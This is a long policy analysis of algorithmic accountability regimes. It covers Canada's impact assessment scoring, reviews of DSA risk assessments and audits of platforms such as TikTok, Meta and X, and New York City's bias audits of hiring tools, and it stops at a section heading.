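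Suppose a federal department buys the CV-screening software to shortlist applicants for its own jobs. It reports that the algorithm is a trade secret, that the scores are hard to explain, that the system uses personal information and that a rejection can affect someone's income for months. With its other answers, this adds up to 58% of the available risk points. The department has also tested the software for bias, consulted its lawyers and privacy staff, and set up an appeals process. These and other safeguards earn it 82% of the mitigation points. Because 82% is above the threshold, the score falls to 0.85 × 58, or about 49%, which puts the system in Level II.

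If the department had skipped one or two safeguards and scored 78% for mitigation, the raw score of 58% would stand and the system would be in Level III. Some duties would be the same, but others would be much heavier.

| Duty | Level II (mitigation score of 82%) | Level III (mitigation score of 78%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | At least one qualified expert | At least one qualified expert |
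| Notice to applicants | A plain-language notice that the department uses automation | The same, plus published documentation of how the system works |
| Human involvement | The system may decide without direct human involvement | A human must make the final decision |
| Approval to operate | No special approval | The department's most senior official |

The main advantage of this rule is that anyone can follow it. A reader who thinks the department was wrong to call the effects of a rejection reversible can change that answer and see how the score changes, which nobody can do with TikTok's "medium" rating. The threshold is crude, though. A difference of four percentage points in the mitigation score determines whether a person has to look at each rejected applicant, while raising the score from 20% to 79% changes nothing. The department also answers the questions about its own safeguards,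 so it has a strong incentive to answer generously when its score is close to 80%.

Departments may also fail to complete the questionnaire at all. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the legal scholar Selbst cites a 2021 *Globe and Mail* report that Canada's privacy commissioner had found that the Department of National Defence skirted the rules.

### Two reviews of the DSA assessments

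Far more people have read the DSA's assessments than Canada's. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil-society organisation, examined three rounds, from 2023 to 2025, for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Its report, *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), concentrates on fundamental rights and compares the assessments with recommendations ECNL had earlier written with the campaign group Access Now. ECNL chose these platforms because it thought them the most likely to affect civic freedoms, so its findings may not hold for online shops or app stores.

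The reports became easier to read over the three years but hardly more informative. In the first round most of them had no section on fundamental rights, and by the third only YouTube's still lacked one. None covered all the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. TikTok named the five rights it considered most relevant and rated the overall residual risk to fundamental rights as medium, but did not explain how it chose the five or which was most at risk. X sorted its risks into three tiers but did not disclose the thresholds between them. YouTube said it had checked its list of risks against every article of the Charter but did not publish the details.

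No platform meaningfully assessed how its own data collection affects privacy. YouTube, for example, considered whether outsiders might obtain users' data, but not how its own profiling and ad targeting affect the people it profiles.

Where companies did give figures, the figures often did not support their claims. X reported that users appealed against about 2% of the labels it uses to restrict a post's reach, and that it reversed its decision in 1% of those appeals. It concluded that the labels were about 99% accurate. Out of 100,000 labelled posts, that would be 2,000 appeals and 20 reversals. Users may have left the other 98,000 labels unchallenged because the labels were right, or because they did not think an appeal was worth the trouble.

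ECNL also found that in the first half of 2025 YouTube reversed 247,357 of the 483,750 moderation decisions that users complained about, or just over half. TikTok restored about 43% of the content in its appeals, while reporting that its automated moderation was more than 98% accurate. A high success rate on appeal is compatible with high overall accuracy, because the people affected by mistakes are the most likely to complain. A platform that removes a million posts and gets 98% of them right still makes 20,000 mistakes. ECNL objects that neither company discussed these reversals in its assessment, although wrongful removals are an obvious risk to freedom of expression.

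Language is another weak point. Article 34 requires companies to take regional and linguistic differences into account, yet X had no moderators for 13 of the EU's 24 official languages. The platforms reported how many moderators they had for each language but did not consider how a shortage would affect its speakers. They also ignored critical research published during the period, including work by Amnesty International's technology programme on TikTok's effects on children.

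A second review, *From First to Second Iteration* (Civil Liberties Union for Europe and European Partnership for Democracy, 2026), covered elections and public debate. It compared the reports that companies published in November 2025 with those from a year earlier, which Reich and Calabrese (2025) had analysed for the same two organisations in *Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes*. The 2026 review counts two rounds of reports where ECNL counts three, because some companies' first public reports were the second they had written. It added LinkedIn to the other five platforms and Google Search, and rated the reports on a five-point scale from "very weak" to "very strong".

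| Company | Treats its own design as a source of risk | Covers a broad range of civic risks | Lets outsiders check whether its measures work | Explains who did the work and whom it consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook and Instagram) | Weak | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
| Google (Search and YouTube) | Weak | Limited | Weak | Limited |
| LinkedIn | Limited | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| TikTok | Limited | Weak | Weak | Weak |
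| X | Limited | Limited | Weak | Weak |

None of the 20 ratings is above "limited", the middle of the scale, and the ratings are lowest for evidence that the measures work. Companies listed many measures but gave no figures from before they introduced them and no comparison with alternatives. They also tended to blame "bad actors", such as foreign governments that spread disinformation. *From First to Second Iteration* argues that this makes the platform look like a neutral space that other people misuse, when its ranking system and payments to creators also influence which political content people see. LinkedIn did the most to consider whether its own design might add to the risk, but largely concluded that its professional character kept the risk down.

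The review does not rate the earlier round company by company, so its conclusion that little had changed is a judgement rather than a measurement. Both reviews also come from organisations that want stronger safeguards and that set the standard themselves. However, anyone can confirm that the figures are missing by reading the reports. The reviews could not establish whether the companies had better evidence and left it out, because the public versions contain redactions and the companies keep the supporting documents unless a regulator asks for them.

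### How the Commission judged TikTok's and Meta's assessments

In 2026 the European Commission published three sets of findings on whether TikTok and Meta had properly assessed how their products keep people watching. These findings are the best guide so far to what the DSA requires of an assessment.

The earliest concerned TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published on 6 February, TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users' physical and mental well-being, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also thought that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and that its parental controls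 required too much time and skill from parents.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) followed on 10 July with similar objections to Meta's assessment, which had left out some design features, including autoplay and infinite scroll. Meta had also disregarded information about minors' use at night and about how optimising short videos and stories could encourage excessive use.

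The November findings on TikTok's "rabbit holes" went further, because TikTok had named some of these risks in its own reports. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that the Commission considered that TikTok had failed to analyse them properly or set suitable safeguards. Its investigators worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to examine about 20,000 videos, deliberately choosing ones that were legal and within TikTok's rules. They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while.

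The findings suggest that a company must do more than list a risk and rate it. It must explain how its own design produces the risk, and it must use the relevant data it already has. If the DSA's special duties extend to ChatGPT's chat function, OpenAI's first assessment could hardly leave out the company's records of how long teenagers talk to ChatGPT at night.

The Commission has not explained how much night-time use is too much, or how a company should turn usage figures into a rating. Both civil-society reviews asked it to publish clearer expectations. Until it does, companies have to infer the standard from press releases about their competitors.

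All three sets of findings are preliminary. Each company can read the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services before deciding whether there was a breach. TikTok has rejected both sets of findings against it, telling Gizmodo that the February findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless". Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) quotes it as calling the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

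The legal basis is also open to dispute. Slaughter and May (2026) notes that the DSA neither prohibits nor defines addictive design, so the February case rests entirely on the general duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the basis of the Meta findings "contestable" and says the decision makes more sense as strategy and symbolism. The objection is stronger against the findings on mitigation than against those on assessment. A duty to mitigate risks effectively does not clearly extend to an instruction to switch off infinite scroll, and Meta can reasonably argue that the choice of measures belongs to the company. But Article 34 expressly requires companies to consider the design of their recommender systems and any effects on minors and well-being, so a company that knows how long children stay up using its app will find it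 harder to defend leaving this out of its assessment.

### What companies know and choose to write

School districts, families and state attorneys general in the United States have sued TikTok and Meta over harm to minors. The courts have released internal company documents as evidence, and these suggest that both companies knew a lot about such harm. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares the documents with the companies' DSA assessments.

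TikTok had measured the kind of night-time use that the Commission accuses it of disregarding. One internal study found that 19% of users aged 13 to 15, and 25% of those aged 16 and 17, were active between midnight and 5 a.m. According to another document, the heaviest tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent more than 242 minutes a day on the app. TikTok's published assessment contains nothing so specific. It does state that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered out certain keywords or hashtags by March 2025, but a reader cannot tell whether that number indicates success or failure.

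The lawsuits also help explain why the safeguards were weak. TikTok's management accepted new screen-time tools on condition that they reduced use by no more than 5%. For a teenager who spends 242 minutes a day on the app, 5% is 12 minutes, which leaves 3 hours and 50 minutes. Employees worried in writing about lost advertising revenue. Many of the tools also had few users, often under 2% of minors. Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not turn on its optional reminders to take a break. Both companies still presented such tools to EU regulators as mitigation.

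TikTok may have had the comparison that critics found missing from its assessments. According to an internal review that Martin describes, citing Bloomberg, TikTok made changes to reduce repetitive feeds but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. By comparing this group with its other users, TikTok could have measured how much difference the changes made.

Chapman and Steinberg acknowledge that this evidence has limits. Most of the released documents support the plaintiffs' case, and the companies have not yet had a full opportunity to respond. Some of the data cover only American users or are several years old, and TikTok has since introduced new safety features. Still, the documents show what kind of evidence a company of this size can produce about its own product when it wants to.

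Selbst predicted much of this in 2021. He argues that impact assessments are most useful when a project's effects are uncertain, the people who understand it have little incentive to study them, and the public has no other way to find out. The people who understand AI systems work for the companies that the law would regulate. They inevitably have considerable discretion over what an assessment includes, and their employers want to make money and avoid lawsuits. An employee who records a serious risk may be creating evidence against the company for a future court case. Selbst does not expect private assessors to solve the problem, because the companies they assess would also be their customers.

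He still thinks assessments are worth requiring. They are meant to make developers consider social effects early, while changes are easy to make, and to leave a record from which policymakers can learn. He expects companies' incentives to frustrate the first aim in the short term. The second is more achievable, since lawmakers can learn something new from even patchy records. He hopes that keeping these records will, over time, help make accountability a normal part of engineering, particularly if the law requires documents at points where developers already pause to take stock.

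The DSA's first three years give this argument some support. There is little sign of a change in culture, since the reports gained better headings but few new facts, though three years may be too short a time to judge. Policymakers, however, have learned something. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a KIDS Act that would ban platforms from choosing content for children based solely on engagement, and officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. The published assessments were only partly responsible, since the investigators also had internal documents and their own tests.

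### The X report that the Commission would not release

People outside the Commission can learn from risk assessments only if they can read them. On 26 September 2023, a journalist asked the Commission for X's first risk assessment, which the Commission had received 12 days earlier. The Commission refused that November, citing X's commercial interests. A month later, it opened an investigation into X, based partly on the same report. In June 2024, it confirmed the refusal, relying on a general presumption against disclosure and adding that disclosure would harm the investigation.

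The journalist complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2025) found that the presumption was unreasonable. EU courts have allowed such presumptions for documents in merger and state-aid cases, where the law gives outsiders no access to the file. But the DSA requires companies to publish their risk assessments, even during an investigation, so a company cannot expect the whole document to stay secret. The Ombudsman recommended that the Commission examine the report and release as much as possible.

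The Commission declined, arguing that releasing reports could undermine its dialogue with companies and that the wish to scrutinise a platform's compliance was a private interest, comparable to a defendant's in a court case. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026), dated 7 May, rejected this reasoning and confirmed the finding of maladministration. The Ombudsman doubted that disclosure would harm the dialogue, because very large platforms have a legal duty to cooperate with the Commission. She also thought that the risks of services used by so many people were plainly a public matter.

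The decision did not get the journalist the full report. MLex's *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law* (2026) notes that the Ombudsman's findings are not legally binding. X had published a redacted version on 27 November 2024, 14 months after the request, and the journalist objected that key parts were missing. The Commission said it had not contested the redactions. It has also written the presumption of secrecy into its general rules on access to documents. Two sets of applicants were challenging those rules in the EU's General Court when the Ombudsman made her recommendation in November 2025. If the rules survive, a reader who suspects that a company has redacted too much will have little chance of getting the missing passages from the Commission.

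## Independent audits of compliance

Article 37 of the DSA requires X to hire an auditor for a yearly audit. The auditor has a right to read the passages that X cut from its risk assessment, even though journalists may never see them. The audit also covers X's other duties under the DSA. Nineteen services published the first audit reports in late 2024, and a third round began to appear in late 2026.

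### Hiring the auditor

Under the European Commission's audit rules, a company must check that the auditor it hires is independent. The rules treat earlier consulting work as a possible conflict of interest, including training, software development, content moderation and even a one-off test of a moderation system. They do not count auditing the company's accounts, so a platform can hire the same accounting firm for both audits.

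Accountants don't usually know much about recommender systems or fundamental rights. The rules therefore allow several firms to share an audit, or one firm to subcontract parts of it. Every firm must be independent, but the firms can meet the expertise requirement collectively.

The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*. The work resembles what they already do for banks. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, a study of the same 19 reports, points out that a bank's auditor examines how the bank monitors suspicious payments rather than reviewing each payment. However, financial auditors rely on standards that took decades to develop, while platforms still report on their moderation using different formats and measures.

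The company and the auditor sign an agreement that lists the obligations to audit, the timetable and a way to settle disputes. They must attach it to the audit report. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* found that EY had agreed with Meta not to give opinions on legal interpretation. EY's report added that defining ambiguous terms was Meta's responsibility. The DSA has many such terms, including "timely", "frequently" and "reasonable", so this agreement let Meta decide much of what EY would check.

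### One obligation from start to finish

Platforms must handle users' complaints about moderation in a timely manner. Facebook takes this to mean within 72 hours, which outsiders know only because its audit report disclosed it. Suppose an auditor is checking a platform that uses the same benchmark.

Before the audit starts, the platform must give the auditor the benchmark, its past measurements and a description of its internal controls, such as an alert when a complaint has waited for two days. The auditor then sets its criteria and a materiality threshold, the level of error that would change its conclusion. For example, it might decide that the platform fails if more than 5% of replies are late. Its report must describe the methods it planned and any changes it made during the audit, so readers can see whether it relaxed its methods.

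The auditor tests the controls first, perhaps by checking whether anyone acts on the alerts. It also analyses the platform's records of when complaints arrived and when users got an answer. If it still has reasonable doubts, it must also run tests, for example by sending complaints from its own accounts and timing the replies. Doubts may come from the auditor's own judgement or from outside sources, such as Commission guidance or a report by the European Board for Digital Services. If the auditor uses a sample, it must choose it without interference from the platform and explain the sample's size.

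To reach a conclusion, the auditor needs "reasonable" assurance, which the rules define as high but not absolute. The table shows which findings would lead to which conclusions.

| What the auditor finds | Conclusion | What the auditor must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of replies took more than 72 hours | Positive | Nothing more |
| 1% took more than 72 hours, but the auditor thinks 72 hours is too long | Positive with comments | Recommend a better benchmark and a date for adopting it |
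| 20% took more than 72 hours | Negative | Recommend how to comply, and by when |
| The platform's records are too poor to tell | None | Explain why it could not conclude |

The second row is the most contentious. Holznagel argues that auditors who accept a company's benchmark test whether the company follows its own reading of the law, although Article 37 of the DSA requires them to assess compliance with the law itself. He thinks auditors should interpret the DSA themselves, even if they sometimes disagree with one another, as courts do. The Commission's rules only partly support him, because they make the company's benchmarks the starting point. New York City avoids the problem by prescribing the calculation for its bias audits of hiring tools.

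The company then replies to the recommendations. In *DSA Audits*, Annabell compared the outcomes at eight social media platforms for one small duty, giving users a way to label posts they are paid to make. All eight passed, four of them with comments. YouTube's auditor, EY, advised it to let people label ordinary videos from its mobile app as well as its website, and YouTube agreed, although it thought it already complied. X had no labelling tool and expected influencers to type hashtags such as #ad. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, recommended a proper label. X declined, partly because FTI had found it compliant without one.

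### Audit risk

No auditor can check every complaint, so it has to decide how much checking is enough. It does this by estimating audit risk, which is the risk that it reaches the wrong conclusion. The Commission's rules name three components:

- Inherent risk is the risk that a service of this kind will break this obligation.
- Control risk is the risk that the company's own controls will fail to prevent or correct the problem.
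- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor will miss it as well.

The rules do not say how to combine them, but financial auditors conventionally multiply them:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose the auditor puts the inherent risk of late replies at 80%, because the platform receives thousands of complaints a day, and the control risk at 50%, because staff often ignore the alerts. Multiplying the two gives a 40% chance of a serious problem that the platform has not fixed. If the auditor wants no more than a 5% chance of wrongly passing the platform, detection risk can be at most 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or 12.5%.

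This figure determines how many complaints to check. If 5% of replies are late, the chance that a random sample of *n* complaints includes no late reply is 0.95 to the power of *n*. That chance falls below 12.5% once the sample reaches 41. If the platform had no working controls, control risk would be 100%, detection risk could be no higher than 6.25%, and the auditor would need to check 55 complaints. The required sample sizes are nearly the same for a platform with ten thousand complaints as for one with half a million, so an adequate sample need not cost much.

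The first two percentages are the auditor's guesses, so the result is only as reliable as those guesses. The method also works best where a breach is easy to recognise, such as a late reply. It is much less useful for Article 34, because an auditor cannot sensibly estimate its chance of overlooking an inadequate risk assessment without some agreement on what one looks like.

### Results of the first three rounds

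KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 reports from the second round and compares them with those from the first. Across all obligations, positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%, positive conclusions with comments fell from 17% to 15%, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG describes this as steady improvement.

KPMG is an auditor in this market and audited TikTok and AliExpress in the first round, so it has an interest in showing that the audits are working. Anyone can check its counts against the public reports, but the counts don't show whether companies complied better or auditors became more lenient. Four services were also new to the second round.

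The three percentages add up to 100 in both years, so they leave out every obligation on which an auditor reached no conclusion. The figures therefore improve when an auditor replaces a negative conclusion with a disclaimer of opinion, even if the company has changed nothing.

The conclusions on individual obligations are more informative than the overall opinions, which look far worse. In the second round, 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion. Only the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive one. Snapchat's was positive with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails one obligation out of fifty gets the same result as one that fails half of them.

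| Obligation, second round | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a contact point for authorities (Article 11(1)) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided (Article 16(5)) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Mitigate those risks (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
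| Give researchers access to public data (Article 40(12)) | 67% | 10% | 0% | 24% |

Auditors were most willing to fail companies on duties with a clear test. Under Article 16(5), a platform must tell the person who reported a post what it decided, without undue delay, and explain how to challenge the decision. An auditor can check a sample of these messages for missing information. Negative conclusions on this duty rose from 15% in the first round to 43% in the second, while the overall share of negative conclusions fell.

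Auditors rarely failed a company's risk assessment, although civil-society reviewers rated nothing above "limited" in the reports published in the same round. The results differed mostly because the two groups used different criteria. Albert read all 19 first-round audits and found that auditors largely checked whether a company had a documented process and had linked each risk to a measure. The reviewers wanted evidence that the measures worked.

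Companies must assess a feature before launching it if it is likely to have a "critical impact". At least three first-round audits, of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, recommended clearer internal policies on when to carry out these extra assessments. To say that a particular launch needed one, the auditor would have had to decide for itself what counts as a critical impact. KPMG thinks the many comments on Articles 34 and 35 reflect how open these articles are to interpretation, and that companies need more guidance. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), which proposes a decision tree for assessing effects on fundamental rights, notes that companies and auditors still lack shared standards.

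The third round was incomplete when Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed it on 1 December 2026 in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, so it is too early to extend KPMG's percentages by another year. Most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, which gives auditors a benchmark that the company did not write.

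The pornography site Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI, its auditor, rejected the argument and found the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Critics had wanted auditors to make this kind of judgement about whether a company's reasons are good enough. But Pornhub has still not changed its policy, and an auditor cannot force it to.

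### How auditors tested algorithms

A positive audit conclusion is only as reliable as the checks behind it. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines these checks in four first-round reports: EY's on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG's on TikTok. It covers three duties that depend on how algorithms behave. Platforms must let users change how the recommender system works, must not show minors advertisements based on profiling, and must not let advertisers target people through profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health or political opinions.

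| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User control over recommendations | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not confirm that the settings worked throughout the period |
| No profiled advertising to minors | Said it had validated how YouTube tells minors from adults, but gave no method or error rate | Accepted the age that users state; Meta shows no advertisements to users it identifies as minors | Reached no conclusion on the broader duty to protect minors, because of a Commission investigation |
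| No targeting by sensitive data | Checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for the data they used | Tested whether the system blocked forbidden keywords |

Most of these checks establish that a setting or rule exists, but provide little evidence about what users see. An advertiser that cannot select "diabetes" might still reach many diabetics by choosing people who follow low-sugar recipes and look at glucose monitors. Meta's audit treats a 13-year-old who enters a false date of birth as an adult. EY found that changing YouTube's settings influenced the recommendations, but did not report by how much.

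Frank auditors could also make their clients look worse. KPMG admitted that it lacked evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender system, and gave TikTok a negative conclusion. EY faced similar difficulties at YouTube but said less about them and gave positive conclusions. A reader who compared only the conclusions would think that TikTok had the worse system, but the difference may be in which conclusions the two auditors were willing to sign.

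Solarova and colleagues trace the problem to methods developed for auditing accounts and office computer systems. A financial control that works today will probably work tomorrow unless someone changes it, but recommender systems keep learning from new data, and their owners constantly run experiments on them. An audit in March may therefore not describe the system in June. The platform's own explanations can also be wrong. The study cites earlier research on accounts that had never posted a comment. For 34% of the videos it showed them, TikTok gave the reason that they had "commented on similar videos".

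The researchers recommend that auditors simulate users. To check whether a platform profiles minors, an auditor could create several accounts for 15-year-olds, use one to watch football and another to watch make-up tutorials, and compare the advertisements shown to each. If the advertisements matched what each account had been used to watch, the platform would need to explain why. This would test more directly what the law regulates, but it is difficult to do well. Small choices, such as how long each account stays online, can change the result, and there is no agreed standard for how large a difference would prove profiling.

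The study also has limits. The researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, which may omit technical detail, and could not check whether the auditors did what they described. They specialise in the simulation method they recommend. They also left out X, whose auditor took a different approach from EY and KPMG.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. In the eight audits of the labelling duty that Annabell studied, the only step every auditor took was to ask the company's managers or the staff responsible how the system worked. Five checked whether other users could see the label. Only Deloitte, auditing LinkedIn, gave its sample size, which was one video. One example can be enough if software behaves the same everywhere, but EY's audit of YouTube had shown that the labelling tool differed between the app and the website.

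EY stated in its YouTube report that it gave no "form of assurance" on how the platform designs, operates and monitors its algorithms, explaining that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may contain their programmers' biases. KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording. Holznagel calls this a white flag, since possible malfunction and bias are good reasons to examine an algorithm. EY did inspect code and documentation for YouTube's recommender system, and confirmed that the main parameters matched what YouTube tells the public. That is a reasonable check on whether YouTube describes its system honestly, but it does not show whether the system harms anyone.

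The same approach would leave large gaps in an audit of ChatGPT, where a model produces nearly everything the user reads. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI has a procedure for reducing false medical answers without finding out how often ChatGPT still gives them.

### Disclaimers during investigations

Many of the missing conclusions concern obligations that the Commission was already investigating. In the first round, EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including the main duties on risk assessment, mitigation and the protection of minors. KPMG left out six provisions for TikTok. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all received disclaimers on Articles 34 and 35.

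The auditors were following a position paper from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. It advises auditors, in many cases, not to reach a conclusion on an obligation under investigation, on the grounds that the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. EY wrote in Facebook's report that it had therefore "not been able to obtain sufficient appropriate evidence" to form an opinion. Albert suspects that auditors also worry about liability. If an auditor passes a platform and the Commission later fines the platform for the same conduct, the auditor may face a lawsuit or a complaint to its professional body.

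Holznagel thinks that these disclaimers have no legal basis. Article 37 tells auditors to assess compliance and makes no exception for obligations under investigation. He considers several possible defences and rejects them:

- Confidentiality would justify removing passages from the public report, but not skipping the work.
- A company's refusal to cooperate might excuse the auditor, but EY wrote that Meta had "cooperated fully", including on requests related to the investigation.
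- A company might claim a right not to incriminate itself. The auditors did not raise this, and companies have only a weak form of that right.

The Commission's audit rules complicate his case a little, because they let an auditor reach no conclusion if it explains why. The dispute is therefore whether someone else's investigation is a good enough explanation.

A Commission investigation seems a poor reason for an auditor to withhold a conclusion. Reasonable assurance does not require the auditor to have seen all the existing evidence, and the auditor has its own right to the company's data, systems and staff. Its conclusion does not bind the Commission, whose rules describe audits as one source of information among several. An investigation is also a sign that something may be wrong. Holznagel argues that it should count as grounds for reasonable doubt, which would oblige the auditor to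 do more testing.

The auditors' position is easier to defend as self-protection. A firm that has to apply vague duties without an agreed standard risks the Commission interpreting them differently. Clearer guidance would reduce that risk, and the public board that some critics have proposed to oversee auditors might also help. When Albert wrote, after the second round, the Commission had not formally said whether it accepted the disclaimers.

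This practice deprives the public of the auditor's view where it would be most useful. If the Commission opened an investigation during the first audit period into how ChatGPT affects minors, OpenAI's auditor could follow the same advice and say nothing about those effects.

### X's change of auditor

X's first audit shows that an auditor can reach conclusions during an investigation. FTI, which does not follow the European Contact Group's advice, audited X's systemic risk duties while the Commission was investigating them. It was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on those duties, under Articles 34(2) and 35(1).

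FTI wrote that it had seen no evidence that X carried out its assessments in a "robust and effective way". X had not properly examined how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks, although Article 34 lists all of these. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but did not produce it. FTI also issued an ordinary disclaimer, giving no conclusion on whether X had kept the supporting documents for its risk assessment, because it had looked for them and could not verify that they existed.

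FTI's most interesting criticism concerned X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, which leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X presented the policy purely as a safeguard, but FTI thought X should also have considered whether leaving the posts up added to the risk. To make this point, FTI had to think about what the policy does, rather than only check X's paperwork.

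FTI noted that X relied on users to report paid posts that lacked labels and had no way of detecting them itself. Annabell thinks this misreads the DSA, which requires platforms to offer a labelling tool but not to police its use. Auditors who interpret the law will sometimes get it wrong, but FTI set out its reasoning, so others could see the mistake and correct it.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X complied with the procedure by giving these reasons, even though it changed nothing.

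For the second round, X replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO followed the group's advice and withheld its conclusions on the obligations over which the Commission was investigating X. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. Albert argues that X chose a firm it could expect to stay silent, and asks whether the companies have already captured the audit system.

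The timing supports this suspicion but does not prove it. Companies may change auditors for many reasons, including cost, and other EU laws require periodic changes to protect the auditor's independence. Pornhub still had FTI as its auditor a year after a negative conclusion. But the audit rules would not stop a company from dismissing an auditor because it disliked the findings.

KPMG describes the second audit of X differently. By its count, every conclusion BDO reached was positive or positive with comments, but BDO gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. The two accounts are compatible if BDO left out the disputed obligations. But the overall opinion is hard to reconcile with the Commission's rules, since BDO had reached no negative conclusion. Facebook's and Instagram's auditors, in the same position, gave no overall opinion.

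The case also shows that the falling share of negative conclusions may be weak evidence of better compliance. In the first round, FTI reached negative conclusions on X's management of systemic risks. In the second, BDO withheld its view, so those negative conclusions dropped out of the statistics even though X had refused to do what FTI recommended.

These gaps could last a long time. The Commission's investigation of X's systemic risk management was still open when Albert wrote. X is also trying to overturn its €120 million fine for breaking transparency rules, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join the case on X's side. If auditors withhold their conclusions until the last appeal is over, X could go years without an audit of the duties that have caused it the most trouble.

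## Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

Compared with the DSA, New York City's Local Law 144 leaves auditors little to interpret. In July 2023 it became the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, specifically those employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. It is also a good test of what an audit duty achieves alone, because it doesn't require employers to study a tool's wider effects before using it or give researchers a right to the data behind the audits.

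### What the law requires

The law covers software that scores, ranks, classifies or recommends candidates, if a computer at least partly determined which inputs matter and how much. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people.

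A company whose recruiters see only the top-scoring tenth of applicants would fall under the law, because the score alone eliminates everyone else. If its recruiters read every application and gave the score no more weight than experience, the law would not apply, even if the software were the same.

Employers and employment agencies may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. Vendors have no duties, partly because the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere, though a vendor may commission an audit and pass it on to customers. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not be employed by the employer or the vendor or have a financial stake in either. The auditor normally works under contract, so this is a second-party audit.

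Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the source of the data, the results for each group and the date it started using the tool. It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice, which can be on the careers page, in the job advertisement, or by letter or email. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

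### The impact ratio

The auditor has to calculate two figures for each group:

selection rate = number selected ÷ number who applied

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 2,000 people apply to the screening company and its software passes 200 of them to recruiters.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
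| Men | 1,200 | 132 | 11% | 1.00 |
| Women | 800 | 68 | 8.5% | 0.77 |

A woman's chance of reaching a recruiter is 77% of a man's. The auditor repeats the calculation for seven racial and ethnic categories and for the 14 combinations of sex and these categories.

Some tools only produce scores and leave the employer to decide who goes through. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Suppose 612 of the men and 388 of the women score above it. Their scoring rates are 51% and 48.5%, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.95. The same scores look nearly equal at the median but clearly unequal at the top tenth, where the company makes its decision. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) object to the median because employers set their own cut-offs, where the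 results can differ.

Local Law 144 sets no passing score for bias audits. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool that rates applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. The law would let an employer with that result publish it and keep using the tool.

Other laws against discrimination still apply. Under the "four-fifths rule", US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group. This is a rule of thumb, so a ratio on either side of 0.8 does not settle whether the method is illegally discriminatory.

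### What the ratio leaves out

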